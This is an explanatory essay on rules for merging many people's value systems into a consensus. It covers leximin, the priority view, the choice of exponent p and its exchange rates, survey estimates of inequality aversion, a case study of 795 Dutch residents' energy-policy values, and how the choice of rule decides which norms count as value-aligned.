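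Leximin also ignores the number of people in another sense. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson derived the rule from a condition under which removing one of two people who are equally well off under every option never changes the ranking. They called this a strong value judgement, and many governments would reject it. If two countries in a European merger had identical value systems, one could drop out without affecting the outcome.

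Leximin is also discontinuous, so a tiny change in the distances can reverse a ranking. Suppose one city budget leaves two residents both at a distance of 0.50, and another leaves one at 0.50 and the other at 0.10. Leximin selects the second budget. If a new survey puts the larger distance under the second budget at 0.501, leximin selects the first, so a difference of 0.001 outweighs a difference of 0.40, although no survey of values is accurate to 0.001. Adding continuity to the conditions of the 1978 theorem rules out both leximin and leximax, leaving only the sum.

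This jump matters less for merging grades, because it occurs when people choose between fixed options, such as two budgets. If the consensus can take any value and the list contains every gap, leximin gives the midpoint on each entry, and an error of 0.001 in an extreme grade moves the midpoint by 0.0005. Leximin can therefore break the ties left by the worst-off rule without making the merged grades unstable, although extreme grades remain just as influential.

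Sen raised a more basic difficulty when he distinguished combining people's interests from combining their judgements about what should be done. He wrote that combining judgements is "not a problem to which leximin can be sensibly addressed". Value systems consist of judgements, so leximin has the same problem here as the worst-off rule, which is that a person with unusual opinions isn't necessarily badly off.

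## Giving extra weight to the distant: prioritarian and mixed rules

Under leximin, the smallest gain to the furthest stakeholder can outweigh any loss to people who remain closer. Under the sum rule, it makes no difference who gains. Many people would prefer a rule in between, under which a gain counts for more, but not infinitely more, when it goes to someone far from the consensus. An exponent between 1 and infinity has this effect, although the same exponent can also represent a purely utilitarian view.

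### Priority without equality

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* starts from an example by Thomas Nagel. A parent has a healthy child and a child with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The children's welfare would be 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb, where the total is 34 instead of 30. A parent who chooses the city thinks that one unit for the second child matters more than five for the first.

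There are two reasons for thinking this. Someone who values equality thinks it is bad in itself that one child is worse off than the other. Under what Parfit calls the priority view, benefits matter more the worse off their recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

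The two views disagree when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. If everyone with good eyesight went blind, the inequality between them and the blind would disappear. Someone who values equality in itself has to accept that this would be an improvement in one respect, even if it was terrible overall. Many people find that absurd, and philosophers call this criticism the levelling down objection. Under the priority view, the change isn't an improvement in any respect.

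Of the rules for merging value systems, only the Marxian principle favours equality itself. It would rank a consensus 0.40 from everybody above one 0.10 from some people and 0.20 from others, so the levelling down objection applies to it directly. Summing distances raised to a power fits the priority view better, because each stakeholder's term depends only on that stakeholder's own distance. The worst-off rule doesn't quite fit either view, despite its egalitarian label. A stakeholder at 0.35 determines the largest distance if nobody is further away, but has no effect on it if somebody else is at 0.36.

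The priority view doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get. Parfit leaves that to judgement, but anyone who uses an exponent to merge value systems has to pick a number.

### One formula, two readings

Suppose every extra 0.1 of distance lowers a stakeholder's welfare by the same amount. At p = 2, moving somebody from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the sum of squares, and moving somebody from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11. The rule is prioritarian because it counts the second loss nearly four times as much, even though both people lose the same amount of welfare.

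If a stakeholder's loss instead grows with the square of the distance, the rule adds up everyone's losses, so it is utilitarian, like the rule Harsanyi's observer uses.

The formula and the consensus are the same in both cases. The two explanations can also be true together. If a stakeholder's loss is the distance raised to the power a, and the people in charge give priority to the worse off by raising the losses to the power b, the result is

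$$\sum_i \left( d_i^{\,a} \right)^b = \sum_i d_i^{\,ab}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of stakeholder i. The exponent p is then a times b. An exponent of 3 could mean that losses grow with the cube of distance and nobody gets priority, that losses are proportional to distance and the distant get a lot of priority, or anything between.

Economists have the same problem with money. An extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a utilitarian also has a reason to give it to the poor person. Layard and Oparina (2026) note in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that when a formula gives less weight to income at higher levels, economists typically attribute this to the falling usefulness of money and not to a dislike of inequality. The British government takes this approach when it compares present and future benefits. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary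 guidance discounting* uses an exponent to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. It sets the exponent at 1.0 and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. An exponent of 1.0 means an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much.

Some philosophers doubt that the two readings differ. They suggest that if a small benefit to a badly-off person improves the outcome more than a seemingly larger benefit to someone else, it may really be the larger benefit. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, says that egalitarians could then disagree with utilitarians only about the size of benefits, not about which outcomes are better. He believes the doubt can be answered but doesn't try to answer it there.

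If p describes how residents' losses grow with distance, it is a fact about them, and a city merging their values could estimate it from the gambles they would accept. But a survey of gambles cannot settle p if it expresses priority, because choosing p is then a moral decision. If the city announces p = 2 without saying which it means, residents will not know whether to challenge its evidence or its moral judgment.

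### The exchange rate

Salas-Molina and colleagues write that exponents other than 1, 2 and infinity are hard to interpret. But every finite exponent sets an exchange rate between people. If two stakeholders have equal social weights, a small reduction in distance for the further one counts

$$\left( \frac{d_{\text{far}}}{d_{\text{near}}} \right)^{p-1}$$

times as much as the same reduction for the nearer one. This follows from the slope of $d^p$, which is $p\,d^{p-1}$. Dividing one stakeholder's slope by the other's cancels the p in front. The rates are as follows:

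| p | 1.2 times as far | Twice as far | Five times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 8 | 125 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 512 | 1,953,125 |

These numbers are easier to argue about than p itself. For example, would it be right to move eight people 0.001 further from the consensus to bring someone twice as far away 0.001 closer? Anyone who thinks the gain exactly balances the loss should choose p = 4. Someone who would accept the trade if it moved two people away, but not three, should choose p between 2 and 2.6.

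The rate holds only for small changes. At p = 2, reducing one stakeholder's distance from 0.6 to 0.3 counts three times as much as reducing another's from 0.3 to 0, although the first starts only twice as far away. Social weights also change the rate. If the further stakeholder has a weight of 3 and the nearer one a weight of 1, the rate is three times as high when the weights are applied after the distances are raised to the power p, and $3^p$ times as high when they are applied before.

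When p is above 1, the slope is zero at distance zero, so moving the consensus very slightly away from a stakeholder who agrees with it perfectly adds almost nothing to the total. A single dissenter therefore always moves the consensus a little, however many people agree with each other.

### How economists measure inequality aversion

The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced a similar exponent for incomes in 1970. His inequality-aversion parameter, ε, makes an extra euro for a poorer person count

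$$\left( \frac{\text{richer person's income}}{\text{poorer person's income}} \right)^{\varepsilon}$$

times as much as an extra euro for a richer one. At ε = 0 only total income matters, and as ε goes to infinity only the poorest person's income does. Atkinson's ε therefore plays the same part as p − 1. The comparison isn't exact, because incomes count upwards from having nothing, whereas distances count downwards from a perfect match.

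Atkinson explained his parameter ε with a leaky bucket, as *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) recounts. Money moves from a rich person to a poor one, but some leaks out on the way. The larger the leak someone would accept, the higher their ε.

In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) asked a random sample of Finns about a leaky transfer from people with more than €3,300 a month to people with less than €800. Of those sampled, 45% replied, and the share of the money lost in the transfer varied between respondents. Even when half the money arrived, only 30% were in favour and 36% were against, which puts the median ε below 0.5. The same questionnaire asked people to choose between two wage distributions, one more equal and the other with higher average pay. Most respondents chose the more equal one even in the version designed for ε = 3, which puts the median above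 3.

The average income of the top group was about four times that of the bottom group. Answers to the first question implied that an extra euro for the poorer group was worth less than two euros for the richer group, while answers to the second implied that it was worth more than sixty. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that the answers may differ because people support fair wages but oppose unconditional transfers to those who don't work. A survey with only one of these questions would have given a precise but misleading answer.

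A high exponent can also sound more extreme than it is. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked Dutch adults to choose between health programmes for two groups with healthy life expectancies of 74 and 62 years. One programme gave the healthier group 7 extra years and the other group 3. The alternative favoured the less healthy group, but its benefit to that group shrank from question to question until the respondent switched. The median respondent would give up 2.5 of the 10 years gained in total to get the more equal result, which corresponds to ε = 5.36. Because the groups' life expectancies are fairly close, a year for the less healthy group then counts only 2.6 times as much as a year for the healthier one. If one group lived twice as long as the other, the same exponent would make a year for the shorter-lived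 group count 41 times as much. These figures come from the 472 of 1,101 respondents who passed checks on understanding and consistency.

Layard and Oparina come closer to separating the two readings because they ask about welfare itself, though neither survey can separate them fully. They asked 2,068 people in the UK to rate each step up a life satisfaction scale that ended at 10, with the step from 2 to 3 set at 100 points. The median rating for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. The corresponding exponent is 0.48. It can't reflect the falling usefulness of money, because the question wasn't about money, but it does assume that each step on the scale is an equal gain in welfare. A fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and that group's answers showed no priority for the worse off.

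A city could ask its residents a similar question about distances from the consensus. If they typically answered that a small improvement for someone twice as far away counts three times as much, p would be about 2.6. But the Finnish results are a reason to ask in several ways. Residents may also reject giving extra weight for distance alone. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a survey of earlier studies, found that many people don't accept that moving income from a richer to a poorer person is always an improvement, and that they care a great deal about why incomes differ. The reasons for disagreement could matter just as much, as with the wheelchair user and the thrifty neighbour.

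### Mixtures, products and floors

An exponent isn't the only way to compromise between the sum and the worst-off. González-Pachón and Romero combined their ethical principles in a weighted mix. Leaving out the Marxian principle, it minimises

$$\lambda \times \text{total distance} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{largest distance}$$

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. A λ of 0.5 looks like an even compromise, but the two quantities have very different sizes. In the Swedish forestry data, the smallest possible total was 184.17, while the smallest possible largest gap was 4. With λ = 0.5 the total swamps the largest gap, and Salas-Molina and colleagues got exactly the same consensus as under the sum rule.

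To fix this, they divide each quantity by the best value it can reach on its own, so that both start at 1. In the forestry data, one unit of the largest gap then counts as much as 46 units of the total. This gave them the balanced mix discussed in the previous section.

The remedy works less well when nearly everyone agrees. In the earlier example of 999 people at 0.3 and one at 0.9, the total distance is at least 0.6 and the largest distance is at least 0.3. Moving the consensus 0.01 from 0.3 towards the dissenter raises the total by 9.98, almost 17 times its minimum, but lowers the largest distance by only a thirtieth of its minimum. The re-weighted mix therefore stays at 0.3, just like the sum rule.

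The result of the mix also changes in jumps as λ varies. For the five stakeholders with grades of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the original mix gives 0.30 when λ is above 0.5, 0.40 when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.55 when λ is below 0.25. Lowering λ from 0.45 to 0.30 therefore has no effect.

The Nash product multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it up. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) surveys it under the name proportional fairness. Doubling one person's welfare makes up for halving another's, which is the same trade-off as Atkinson's ε = 1. The product is zero if anyone's welfare is zero.

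The great advantage of the Nash product is that it doesn't require a common unit of welfare. If we multiply all of one person's welfare numbers by five, every product becomes five times as large, so the ranking stays the same. This avoids the problem of the missing weights in Harsanyi's theorem. But we do need to know where each person's welfare is zero. In a negotiation, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. The four friends could travel separately if they didn't agree, but residents who share one city budget have no obvious equivalent. For the five stakeholders, the Nash product gives a consensus of 0.35 if we set zero at a distance of 1.0, and 0.40 if we set it at 0.7.

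A third possibility is to set a floor that nobody may fall below, and to use the sum above it. For value systems, the floor is a maximum distance. This is close to the mixed principle that Rawls regarded as his strongest rival. If no stakeholder may be more than 0.45 from the consensus, the five stakeholders get a consensus of 0.45, the lowest grade that keeps the fifth within the limit. The compromises compare as follows:

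| Rule | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (p = 2) | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Re-weighted mix | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Nash product, zero welfare at distance 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Nash product, zero welfare at distance 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Maximum distance of 0.45, then the sum | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.45 |

A floor is easy to explain to the public, and it suits cases where some outcomes are intolerable and the rest are matters of taste. But it gives absolute priority to anyone beyond the limit and none to anyone inside it. With a limit of 0.4, the single dissenter among 1,000 people would move the consensus from 0.3 to 0.5. With a limit below 0.35, no consensus would keep all five stakeholders within the limit.

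Chen and Hooker also cover less rigid schemes, which switch between maximizing total utility and prioritizing the worst-off when inequality, or the loss in total utility from reducing it, passes a threshold. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen et al. propose a version that combines leximin with total utility and has a single parameter intended to be meaningful in practice.

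### Priority under risk

The priority view can recommend a choice that worsens everybody's prospects. Parfit credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with noticing this and illustrates it with two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at a welfare level of 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which is which. One treatment would raise the person at 10 to 20, and another would raise the person at 80 to 91. Each man has an even chance of being in either position, so his expected gain is 5 from the first treatment and 5.5 from the second. The second treatment gives both men better prospects, yet prioritarians recommend the first.

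They must therefore reject the Pareto condition for gambles, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Parfit accepts this. He points out that we know the second treatment would in fact be worse for the man who is badly off, even though we don't know who he is.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to what the priority view implies when only one person is involved. Suppose that Tom is equally likely to end up at a well-being level of 10 or 80, and we have to choose his treatment before we know which. Choosing the treatment with the larger expected gain seems reasonable, because the possible loss and the possible gain are both his. Prioritarians would still choose the treatment that helps him more if he ends up at 10, even though its expected gain is smaller. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think prioritarians overlook the difference between balancing one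 person's possible futures and balancing the interests of different people.

Parfit answers that Tom's chances and the treatments' effects on him are the same whether or not Ted exists. If Tom could justly complain about the second treatment when Ted is there, he could make the same complaint when he is alone. This is a good argument for treating the two cases alike, but it doesn't show which treatment is right, since a utilitarian could accept it and choose the second treatment in both cases. The original objection also draws on surveys about health care, and Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, questions whether their findings support it.

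For value systems, the objection depends on what p means. Suppose one procedure would leave two residents each 0.30 from the consensus, and another would toss a coin to decide which of them gets a perfect match and which ends up 0.56 away. The coin toss gives each resident a lower expected distance, 0.28, but at p = 2 the first procedure is better because its squared distances add up to 0.18 instead of 0.31.

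If welfare falls linearly with distance, the city has chosen the procedure that gives both residents worse prospects. If welfare losses grow with the square of distance, the first procedure gives both better prospects, and there is no conflict. This objection applies only to the prioritarian reading of p.

### Whether an intermediate exponent is safe

The choice of exponent would matter less if everything above a low value gave nearly the same consensus. That was roughly so for the seven people in the forestry case, though Salas-Molina and colleagues warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The exchange rate shows why a larger group behaves differently. When almost everyone is in one place, a lone dissenter has to outweigh the combined losses of all the others, and this takes a much higher exponent:

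| p | Four people at 0.3, one at 0.9 | 999 people at 0.3, one at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.532 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.490 |
| infinity | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With p = 3, the consensus lies two-thirds of the way from the sum rule's result to the worst-off rule's in the small group, but only 6% of the way in the large group. A city therefore can't take its exponent from a study of seven people, or even of 34 countries, and expect the same balance.

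This is another reason to doubt Abia Alonso and colleagues' claim that intermediate exponents carry "no risk" of bias. An intermediate exponent can overrule a majority, as p = 4 does with the five stakeholders, and it can also give a small minority almost as little influence as the sum rule does. At p = 2, one dissenter among 1,000 moves the consensus by less than 0.001. The "no risk" entry may mean that an intermediate exponent avoids the two extremes, which is true, but every exponent still favours some people over others.

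The same guidelines suggest using an intermediate exponent to correct for low turnout among poorer residents. This works only if poorer residents are also the furthest from the consensus. Suppose that half of a city's population has a low income, but only 20 of 100 respondents do. Those 20 give thrift a priority of 0.5. Of the 80 richer respondents, 70 give it 0.6 and 10 give it 1.0. The consensus is 0.60 at p = 1, 0.62 at p = 2 and 0.68 at p = 3, so each increase in p moves it further from the poorer respondents and closer to the 10 richer ones at 1.0. Giving each low-income respondent a social weight of 4 corrects for the turnout directly and lowers the consensus at p = 2 to 0.575.

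## How the choice changed the consensus among 795 Dutch residents

In the spring of 2020, after earlier sustainable-energy projects had met public resistance, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what they found important for future energy policy. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) merged the value systems of 795 participants, a much larger group than the seven forest users or the 34 countries, at exponents from 1 to infinity. The consensus was nearly empty at both ends of this range.

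### From points and reasons to value systems

Each participant divided 100 points among six options and could then explain the choice in writing. A panel of 45 citizens had helped develop the options. According to TU Delft, which analysed the answers, 1,376 residents took part. Of these, 876 gave at least one written reason. Four annotators read the reasons and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

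Fairness isn't among the five values, although TU Delft lists the fair distribution of benefits and burdens as one of the participants' main concerns. People mostly raised it when they described their worries, but the researchers identified values only from the reasons people gave for how they assigned their points. Changing the exponent can't add a value that was left out at this stage.

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for estimating each resident's value system. The method produces a ranking of the five values and a table of 30 entries linking values to options. An entry is 1 if the resident considers the value relevant to the option and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with the same table, which links a value to an option if at least 20 written reasons connect them. The method then corrects each resident's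 table where it conflicts with their own reasons.

A value's score is the total points a resident gave to the options linked to it. Suppose a resident gives 30 points to the municipality taking the lead, 40 to residents doing it themselves, 10 to the market and 20 to a few large sites. The starting table links cost-effectiveness to every option, so that value scores 100. Nature scores 90, leadership and cooperation score 80 each, and self-determination scores 70. If the resident's reasons mention cooperation but never leadership, cooperation moves ahead of leadership.

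This method favours cost-effectiveness. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) found that cost-effectiveness came first or joint first for every participant when preferences were estimated from the points alone. When only the written reasons were used, leadership came first on average. The combined method, which matched human judgement best, still ranks cost-effectiveness first. But human judgement was an unreliable standard, since two evaluators who compared pairs of values for the same participants agreed on only 122 of 269 comparisons (45%). Which value leads the consensus may therefore depend as much on the estimation method as on p.

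### The merged ranking

Position 1 is the top of a resident's ranking and position 5 the bottom. With equal weights, the merged positions were:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
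| infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues treat two values as tied unless their positions differ by more than 0.05. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first because both have a median position of 2. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness ranks first alone, though its lead over nature shrinks from 0.39 to 0.15. At p = infinity, all five values tie.

Position 3 is halfway between first and last, so the worst-off rule assigns it to any value that one resident ranks first and another ranks last, however the other 793 residents rank it. Position 3 is also worse than the residents' average position for each of the five values, because tied values share the better place.

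In a large group this outcome is close to certain, so the municipality could have predicted this consensus before asking anyone. If 1% of a population puts a value last, a random group of 10 has a 90% chance of including nobody who does. For a group of 795, the chance is about 1 in 3,000.

### The merged links

For the links between values and options, the sum rule fails as well. At p = 2, a merged link is simply the share of residents who have it. The strongest link for each option was:

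| Option | Average points | Value most often linked to it | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership | 45.2% |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination | 39.6% |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape | 34.9% |
| Focus on storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness | 12.1% |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness | 13.4% |
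| Become the country's energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness | 7.5% |

At p = 1, all 30 links are 0 because no link had majority support, and the median of a list of zeros and ones is 1 only if more than half of the entries are ones. Taken literally, this consensus means that no value is relevant to any energy policy, which few residents can have believed.

At p = infinity, all 30 links are 0.5, because for each link at least one resident has it and at least one doesn't. Leadership is therefore linked equally to the municipality taking the lead and to becoming the country's energy supplier, although about 359 residents made the first link and about three made the second.

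Between these ends, a merged link depends only on p and on the share s of residents who have it. The combined distance is smallest at

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(p-1)}}$$

For three of the links, this gives:

| Link | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, municipality takes the lead | 0 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Cost-effectiveness, the market decides | 0 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
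| Leadership, energy supplier | 0 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The first link is more than a hundred times as strong as the third at p = 2, about eight times as strong at p = 3, and only 1.4 times as strong at p = 10.

Software couldn't use the links from either end of the scale to recommend a policy, because when all 30 links are equal, the six options score the same however the values are ranked. At p = 2, each option's five links add up to 0.79 for the municipality taking the lead, 0.78 for residents doing it themselves and 0.52 for a few large sites. These three options also received the most points.

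The zeros at p = 1 partly depend on how the researchers coded the links. The shares closely follow the number of written mentions, so a resident who wrote nothing about an option seems to count as having no links to it. Liscio and colleagues describe fuller tables, in which the average participant has 15.7 of the 30 links. Since that is more than half of the links, at least one link must be held by more than half of the participants, and the sum rule wouldn't return all zeros.

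### The price of a smaller maximum

Lera-Leri and colleagues also measured how far the residents were from each consensus. Moving from the sum rule to the worst-off rule had these effects:

| | Largest distance at p = 1 | Largest distance at p = infinity | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 3.0 | 2.0 | Up 8% |
| Links | 1.0 | 0.5 | About seven times as large |

The sevenfold figure looks somewhat high. The published shares average 0.093, which is the mean distance when every merged link is 0, and 0.5 is 5.4 times that.

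The worst-off rule increases the average resident's distance from the consensus only slightly for the rankings, because residents' positions are spread over the whole scale and the middle is never very far away. The increase is much larger for the links, because more than 90% of the entries are 0 and a merged link of 0.5 is half the scale away from each of them. The average resident has fewer than three links, so their total distance over all 30 entries is below 3 under the sum rule and exactly 15 under the worst-off rule. For the links, the worst-off rule halves the largest single gap but leaves the average resident more than five times as far from the consensus.

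Figures like these measure the trade-off each exponent makes, but they can't determine which trade-off is right. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave that judgement to the decision-maker. Someone who thinks nobody's ranking should be three places away from the consensus may readily accept an 8% increase in the mean. At p = infinity, the municipality also gives up the ranking itself, a loss the mean doesn't measure.

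### Transition and limit points

Lera-Leri and colleagues define two reference points to help decision-makers choose the exponent p. The transition point is the exponent whose consensus is equally far from the results of the sum rule and the worst-off rule. They call exponents below it utilitarian and exponents above it egalitarian. The limit point is the exponent beyond which the consensus is approximately the same as under the worst-off rule. In the Dutch data, the transition point was near 3 for both the rankings and the links. The limit point was 13 for the rankings and 15 for the links, about twice as high as in the European data.

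Both landmarks depend on how the residents' views are distributed. Each link starts at 0 under the sum rule and ends at 0.5 under the worst-off rule, and by the formula above it reaches the halfway mark of 0.25 at

$$p = 1 + \frac{\ln\frac{1-s}{s}}{\ln 3}$$

The transition point is 1.2 for the link that 45.2% of residents have, 2.7 for the one that 13.4% have, and about 6 for the one that only three residents have. An exponent of 3 is therefore "egalitarian" for the first two links and "utilitarian" for the last, and the overall transition point of about 3 combines these different values. Lera-Leri and colleagues warn of a similar problem when the two parts of a value system, the rankings and the links, have different transition points. One exponent can then be utilitarian for one part and egalitarian for the other, so they recommend plotting both before choosing.

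The limit point can also mislead, because the consensus may still be changing there. Lera-Leri and colleagues place it where raising p by one hardly reduces the combined distance. At p = 15, the link held by three residents has only reached 0.40. Cost-effectiveness is still at 2.74 at p = 10, so it probably leads the ranking at the limit point of 13, although it has no lead at infinity.

### Several agreements instead of one

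Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues re-analysed the consultation in 2026, using value systems for 876 participants. They scored each method by how satisfied it would leave the participants, measured as minus the sum of the squared, priority-scaled gaps described earlier, so a perfect match scores zero. For the links, the worst-off rule kept every participant's score within a narrow range, from -12.33 to -8. The sum rule produced the widest range of any method and left some participants very dissatisfied.

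The researchers' method, which finds a separate consensus for each group, gave most participants higher satisfaction than the worst-off rule and avoided the sum rule's very low scores. The researchers themselves set how far participants would concede, based on the distances between participants. Four settings, from strict to lenient, produced 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups. Many of the 45 groups had only one member, who therefore matched the group's consensus perfectly.

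Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues consider the eight groups the best compromise. One group ranks becoming the country's energy supplier first and another ranks it last. Among all 1,376 participants in the consultation, 58% gave this option no points, so a single consensus would hide how well the option suits some residents' values. The researchers suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas, which would work only if people with similar values live near each other.

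The satisfaction scores don't apply directly to the 2024 results, because the two studies seem to have coded the links differently. If every merged link were 0.5, as in 2024, nobody could score above about -11.7 under the 2026 formula, yet some participants reached -8.

Squaring the distances can also change which rule scores better. For the link between leadership and the municipality taking the lead, residents are on average 0.45 from the sum rule's consensus of 0 and 0.50 from the worst-off rule's consensus of 0.5. The average squared distances are 0.45 and 0.25, so squaring puts the worst-off rule ahead. The group method has a further advantage because the researchers scored it on the quantity it maximises, total satisfaction within each group. The sum rule minimises plain distance and would have scored better on that measure.

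## How the choice decides which norms count as aligned

A government or a software designer usually merges value systems to judge norms against the merged system. The choice of the exponent p can determine which norms count as aligned. In the European data, when countries are weighted by population, a norm permitting same-sex couples to become parents is aligned at p = 1 but misaligned at p = 2. The norm is misaligned at both values of p if all countries are weighted equally.

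### Scoring a norm by where it leads

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scoring method that several later papers build on. It describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes where the actions lead. For example, payday leads to a state in which a worker has the full salary if there is no income tax, or 80% of it if the tax is 20%.

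For each person and each value, a preference function gives every step a number from -1 to 1, which is positive if the new state is better by that value. The alignment of a norm n is the average of these numbers:

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{(s,\,s')} \mathrm{Prf}(s, s')$$

The sum runs over every step, from a state s to the next state s', on every path the norm allows, and L is the total number of steps. A positive average means the norm is aligned with that value for that person. There are usually too many paths to list, so software samples them at random. The formula treats all steps as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

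They illustrate the method with a repeated game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 points and the other player gains nothing. A fixed tax takes a third of every gain, and an incremental tax takes 5 of the 9 points. Suppose both players have 6 points before such a round. On one reading of "equality", a state is better if the gap between the players is a smaller share of the larger total. On another, which hardly deserves the name, a state is better if one's own total is higher. For this round, the scores are:

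| Norm | Totals after the round | Smaller gap | Defector's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 and 15 | -0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fixed tax | 6 and 12 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incremental tax | 6 and 10 | -0.4 | 0.4 |

The two readings rank the norms in opposite orders. Sierra and colleagues also simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds. Whenever one player always made the same choice, the incremental tax scored best on the first reading. On the second reading, having no tax always scored at least as well as any tax.

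Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use alignment scores to search for norms. A designer gives each norm adjustable settings, such as tax rates, and writes a function that defines what each value means in that context. An optimisation algorithm then looks for the settings with the highest alignment. The method also measures how poorly norms optimised for one value align with another. But Montes and Sierra give the designer "complete control on the meaning of values", so a designer who writes the first reading of equality into the function has chosen between the two readings before aggregation begins.

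### Merging before or after scoring

A group can merge its members' value systems first and score a norm against the consensus, or it can score the norm for each member and then merge the scores. Sierra and colleagues point out that the order of such steps can change the result, though not if every step is a plain average. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, use plain averages, which correspond to p = 2. They warn that choosing a utilitarian or an egalitarian method instead can "profoundly influence the alignment outcome", but they don't test this.

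Plain averages are safe only if every value has the same priority. Suppose a city wants to replace its service counters with a website. The first resident cares mainly about thrift and thinks the website will save money but shut out people who aren't online. The second cares mainly about equal access and thinks it will cost a lot but help people who can't travel. Multiplying each priority by the matching judgement and adding the results gives these scores:

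| | Priority of thrift | Judgement under thrift | Judgement under equal access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 0.9 | 0.5 | -0.9 | 0.36 |
| Second resident | 0.1 | -0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Consensus | 0.5 | -0.2 | -0.2 | -0.20 |

Both residents want the website, but the consensus rejects it, and the consensus is the same for every exponent p above 1. This happens because priorities and judgements are merged separately, which loses the connection between what each resident cares about and what that resident expects. In the earlier example of the library, the park and the bus lane, taking the mean instead of the median restored a package that everybody wanted, but it doesn't solve the problem here.

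Scoring first avoids this, because the median, mean and midpoint of a list of positive scores are all positive. But it evaluates only one norm at a time, whereas a consensus value system can be reused for the next norm. The result also depends on the exponent. If two people in a group of three hold the first reading of equality and the third is the defector with the second reading, the incremental tax has the highest median score. The midpoints are 0 for all three norms, so the norms tie under the worst-off rule.

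Some researchers postpone merging value systems or avoid it. Osman's *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025) describes software agents that assess norms by one another's value systems as well as their own, which could help them negotiate. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats the values of different groups as separate objectives and optimises them all at once. This typically produces several options, each better for some groups and worse for others, so someone still has to choose one.

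### Two norms in Europe

Barez and Torr suggest the European Values Study as a test for methods like theirs. Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the priorities and judgements of 34 countries, which makes a simple version of this test possible, but they didn't use the result to score norms. Their data contain judgements of actions, not of the states that follow, so the score below is the one used for the website, which multiplies each priority by the matching judgement and adds up the results. A norm permitting an action counts as aligned if the score is positive.

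With countries weighted by population, the merged figures for parenthood by same-sex couples are:

| p | Priority of religiosity | Judgement under religiosity | Judgement under permissiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.495 | -0.128 | 0.059 | -0.03 |
| 3 | 0.521 | -0.154 | 0.015 | -0.07 |
| infinity | 0.580 | -0.148 | -0.077 | -0.12 |

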